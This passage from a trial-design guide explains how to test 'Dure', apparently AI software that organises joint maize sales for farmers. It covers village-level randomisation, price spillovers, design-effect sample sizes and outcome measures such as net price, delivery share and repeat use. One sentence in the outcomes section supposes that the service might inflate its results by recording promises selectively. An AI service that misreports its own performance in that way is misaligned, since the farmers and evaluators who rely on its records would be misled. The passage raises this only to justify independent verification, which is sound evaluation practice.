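Comparing the organiser's villages with the third group would show the effect of joint sales, and comparing Dure's villages with the organiser's would show what the software adds. The Dure and organiser villages would need the same scales, buyers, lorry money and cash advances. If only the Dure villages got advances, for instance, the effect of the cash might be mistaken for an effect of the software.

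#### Why villages and not farmers

Giving Dure to half the farmers in each village would be cheaper, but the result would be misleading. Suppose a trader usually pays 22 cents a kilogram, and farmers using Dure clear 27 cents by sending a lorry to town. To keep some business, the trader raises his price to 25 cents for everyone else. A comparison within the village would show a gain of 2 cents, even though Dure had raised its users' earnings by 5 cents a kilogram and their neighbours' by 3.

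Villages that share a trader can have the same problem. Researchers could choose villages far enough apart that few buyers visit both, or put all the villages around one market in the same group. Kudu's trial assigned whole subcounties and still affected prices outside them, so researchers should also record prices in nearby villages outside the trial.

#### How many villages

Farmers in the same village have the same road, rain and buyers, so their prices tend to move together. Interviewing a second farmer there therefore adds less information than interviewing one somewhere else. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample they would otherwise need by

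1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of farmers interviewed in each village and r is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means that neighbours are no more alike than strangers, and 1 means that they are identical. With 20 farmers per village and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Twenty farmers in one village then provide about as much information as seven unrelated farmers.

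Suppose prices typically vary by 5 cents around their average, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 1.5 cents. They would need about 175 farmers in each group if the farmers' prices were unrelated to one another. The table shows the effect of interviewing several farmers per village.

| Farmers interviewed per village | Multiplier | Villages needed per group | Interviews per group |
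|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 175 | 175 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 34 | 340 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 26 | 520 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 22 | 880 |

Interviewing 40 farmers per village instead of 20 adds 360 interviews but reduces the number of villages needed by only four. With this correlation, a village can never provide more information than ten unrelated farmers would, however many people the researchers interview there.

The difference between Dure and a human organiser is likely to be smaller than the difference between a joint sale and no joint sale. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times the sample, so a 0.75-cent difference would require about 102 villages per group. A trial with 26 villages per group might show that joint sales work but be too small to show whether the AI helps.

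#### What to measure

The main result should be the net price, which is what a farmer keeps per kilogram after transport, fees and losses. Researchers should average it over all the maize the sampled farmers sell, including sales to traders. If half the crop goes through Dure at 26 cents net and the rest sells for 22, the village average is 24 cents. Reporting only the 26 cents would hide that Dure handled only half the crop. Total income matters too, because a family may respond to a better price by selling less and eating more.

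The second measure is the share of promised produce, by weight, that farmers deliver. A cautious organiser could reach 100 percent by accepting only the most reliable farmers, so the researchers should also report the total weight and the number of sellers. They should weigh the sacks themselves or check the scales, since a service could otherwise improve its results by recording promises selectively.

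Repeat use shows whether farmers think the service is worth the trouble. The researchers should follow at least two harvests and count how many farmers who sold jointly the first time do so again the next, leaving out those with nothing to sell. During the second harvest, they should stop any promotion that would not continue after the trial. Dure's own records would not be enough, because farmers who kept the buyer's number and arranged the next sale themselves would look like lost users even if they were doing very well.

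Results for women and for the farmers with the least to sell need to be reported separately, because an average gain could come entirely from larger farmers, who have the most maize and probably the best phones. Researchers need to choose these groups in advance and interview enough people in each, or the results from smaller samples will be too uncertain to use.

Finally, the researchers should record what each sale costs to arrange, including unpaid time. Suppose an organiser spends six hours, valued at $1 an hour, arranging a sale of twenty farmers' maize by hand, and Dure cuts this to two hours but sends each farmer five texts. At one cent a text, arranging the sale with Dure costs $3 instead of $6. At five cents a text, it costs $7, and the village would do better arranging the sale by hand unless Dure also got farmers a higher price.
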